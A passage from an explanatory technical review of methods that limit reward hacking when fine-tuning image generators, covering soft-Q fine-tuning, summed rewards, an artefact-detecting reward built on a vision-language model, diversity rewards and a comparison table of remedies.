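where the average covers the images that the base model could still develop from that array. If it could develop two images with equal probability, scoring 5 and 7, and α is 1, then Q is about 6.4. This is higher than the ordinary average of 6 because the better image counts for more.

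Computing Q exactly would require generating many finished images at every step. Kang and colleagues instead score a single preview of the finished image and follow the gradient of that score through one denoising step. They therefore don't need to train a separate value network or backpropagate through the long chain of steps that made gradients extremely large in Clark and colleagues' experiments.

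As in Demon, the preview is least reliable early in generation. A diffusion network's one-step estimate is an average of the possible images, so it may be a blur that resembles none of them. Kang and colleagues use a consistency model to get a sharper preview. They also give less weight to early steps by multiplying the reward by γ^(t−1), where t counts down to 1 at the last step (this γ is unrelated to the one in PRNO). If γ were 0.9, the first of 50 steps would get 0.6% of the last step's weight. A buffer of earlier images lets the model keep learning from rare ones that were both varied and high-scoring.

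Kang and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL, with the aesthetic score and HPSv2 as rewards. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, two methods that follow the gradient, ReFL and DRaFT, reached high aesthetic scores, but their images became much less varied and matched the prompts less well. DDPO didn't reach a comparable aesthetic score. Kang and colleagues report that their method achieved higher rewards than the alternatives while preserving variety. They compared it with versions of DDPO and DRaFT that also had a KL penalty, which is a fairer test than comparing it only with unpenalised methods.

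Scoring a single preview takes much the same shortcut as the guidance that Dandapanthula and Boffi criticised, so in theory the trained model may still differ from the true KL optimum even if training runs perfectly.

The method needs a differentiable reward, so for black-box problems Kang and colleagues use a differentiable substitute. The optimiser can then also exploit errors in the substitute.

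### Combining rewards

A developer can also leave the optimiser alone and change what it optimises. The simplest change is to add several rewards together. Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on a combination that Clark and colleagues had used before:

combined reward = 10 × PickScore + 2 × HPSv2 + 0.05 × aesthetic score

The gain carried over to unseen prompts, where the combined reward rose from 2.89 to 3.21 for general prompts and from 2.98 to 3.21 for photographs. This doesn't rule out reward hacking, because all three measures were part of the reward.

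Summing rewards makes hacking less attractive but doesn't rule it out, because a large enough gain on one reward can still outweigh losses on the others. Under the same formula, the base model in the KL sweep would score 3.00 and DDPO 2.99, so the combined reward would not favour DDPO's nearly identical images. But PRDP with the weakest penalty, which also produced nearly identical images, would score 3.05, slightly more than the base model. PRDP with β = 1 would score highest, at 3.19, ahead of β = 10 at 3.15.

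Combining rewards also can't correct an error that none of them detects. Hong and colleagues, for example, still found distorted objects after training Janus-Pro on HPS and Grounding DINO together.

### A reward for the missing quality

Hong and colleagues' answer is ArtifactReward, a score for how free an image is from unrealistic distortions. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available vision-language model, whether an image contains such artefacts and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

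ArtifactReward = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

ArtifactReward leaves the language model's weights unchanged. An automatic procedure uses only about 200 labelled examples to reword the question until the model's answers separate good images from flawed ones. On the 202 pairs on which most existing rewards failed, ArtifactReward scored the artefact-free image higher in 161 and the flawed one higher in 39, with two ties. Its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward, the next best. The comparison is fair only if these pairs were not used to choose the wording.

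The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, before and after adding ArtifactReward to its training. Consistency is how well the image fits the prompt. T2I-R1 is an existing training method that combines four rewards.

| Original reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.296 → 0.300 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.291 → 0.315 |
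| Fine-tuned judge | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.321 → 0.334 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.319 → 0.334 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.337 → 0.344 |

Realism rose in every case, and aesthetic quality fell whenever HPS was part of the original reward. When HPS was the only original reward, the model lost about 28% of its gain in aesthetic quality over the untrained Janus-Pro. This may be a reasonable trade, since some of that gain came with the oversaturated colours that HPS encourages.

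The type of reward seems to matter more than the number of rewards. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS raised realism by 0.03, while adding ArtifactReward raised it by 0.12. T2I-R1's four rewards produced less realism than HPS and ArtifactReward together. A developer who has found a specific failure may therefore gain more from one reward that detects it than from several general ones.

A blank image contains no distorted objects, so it could score well on ArtifactReward, which only makes sense alongside a reward that checks the content. In the test, ArtifactReward also scored the flawed image higher in about one pair in five, which gives an optimiser errors to exploit. Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model, so the gains may differ in size for diffusion models.

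### Rewarding variety across a set of images

A reward that scores each image separately cannot stop the loss of variety that Jena and colleagues describe. A distribution-wise reward scores a set of images together, so repeating the best image can lower the score. Hong and colleagues note that *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* used such a reward to encourage diversity and fairness.

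A model with only two possible images shows how it works. Let their scores be r_1 and r_2, with r_1 the higher, and let p be the probability of the first. One can add a reward for variety by maximising

p · r_1 + (1 − p) · r_2 + λ · [ 1 − p² − (1 − p)² ]

The term in square brackets is the chance that two random images from the model differ. Setting the slope to zero gives

p = ½ + (r_1 − r_2) / (4λ)

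or p = 1 if this would be larger than 1. With scores of 6.2 and 6.0 and λ = 0.5, the model produces the better image 60% of the time, and its average score is 6.12 instead of 6.2. If λ were below 0.1, it would always produce the better image, as it would with no reward for variety.

A reward for diversity across a set of images doesn't have to be differentiable, because policy gradient methods need only the value of the score. But it can't make the images realistic. A model could score well with a varied set of oversaturated animal pictures, so the diversity reward has to be combined with something that protects the quality of each image.

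### The remedies side by side

The figures in the last column come from different experiments and don't rank the methods. RSA-FT, which flattens the reward, is included for comparison.

| Method | Needs the reward's gradient? | What it constrains | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No | Uses only ordinary images from the base model | Aesthetic score of 6.11, against 9.04 for DNO |
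| PRNO | Yes, in the tests of the penalty | Which numbers the noise contains | Slightly slower for brightness, almost nothing for the aesthetic score |
| MIRA | Yes, but MIRA-DPO doesn't | Intended to be the distribution of images | Aesthetic score of 5.65, against 9.04 for DNO |
| PRDP, β = 10 | No | KL divergence of the denoising path | Aesthetic score of 7.45, against 9.70 with β = 0.1 |
| Soft-Q fine-tuning | Yes, or a differentiable substitute | KL divergence at each denoising step | None reported against the other methods |
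| Early stopping | No | Length of the optimisation | Whatever later training would have added |
| RSA-FT | Yes | Sensitivity to small changes in the image and weights | None on Stable Diffusion v1.5, where the reward rose |
| ArtifactReward | No | Visible distortions | Aesthetic quality of 0.55 instead of 0.61 when added to HPS |
| Distribution-wise reward | No | Variety within a set | Depends on the weight given to variety |
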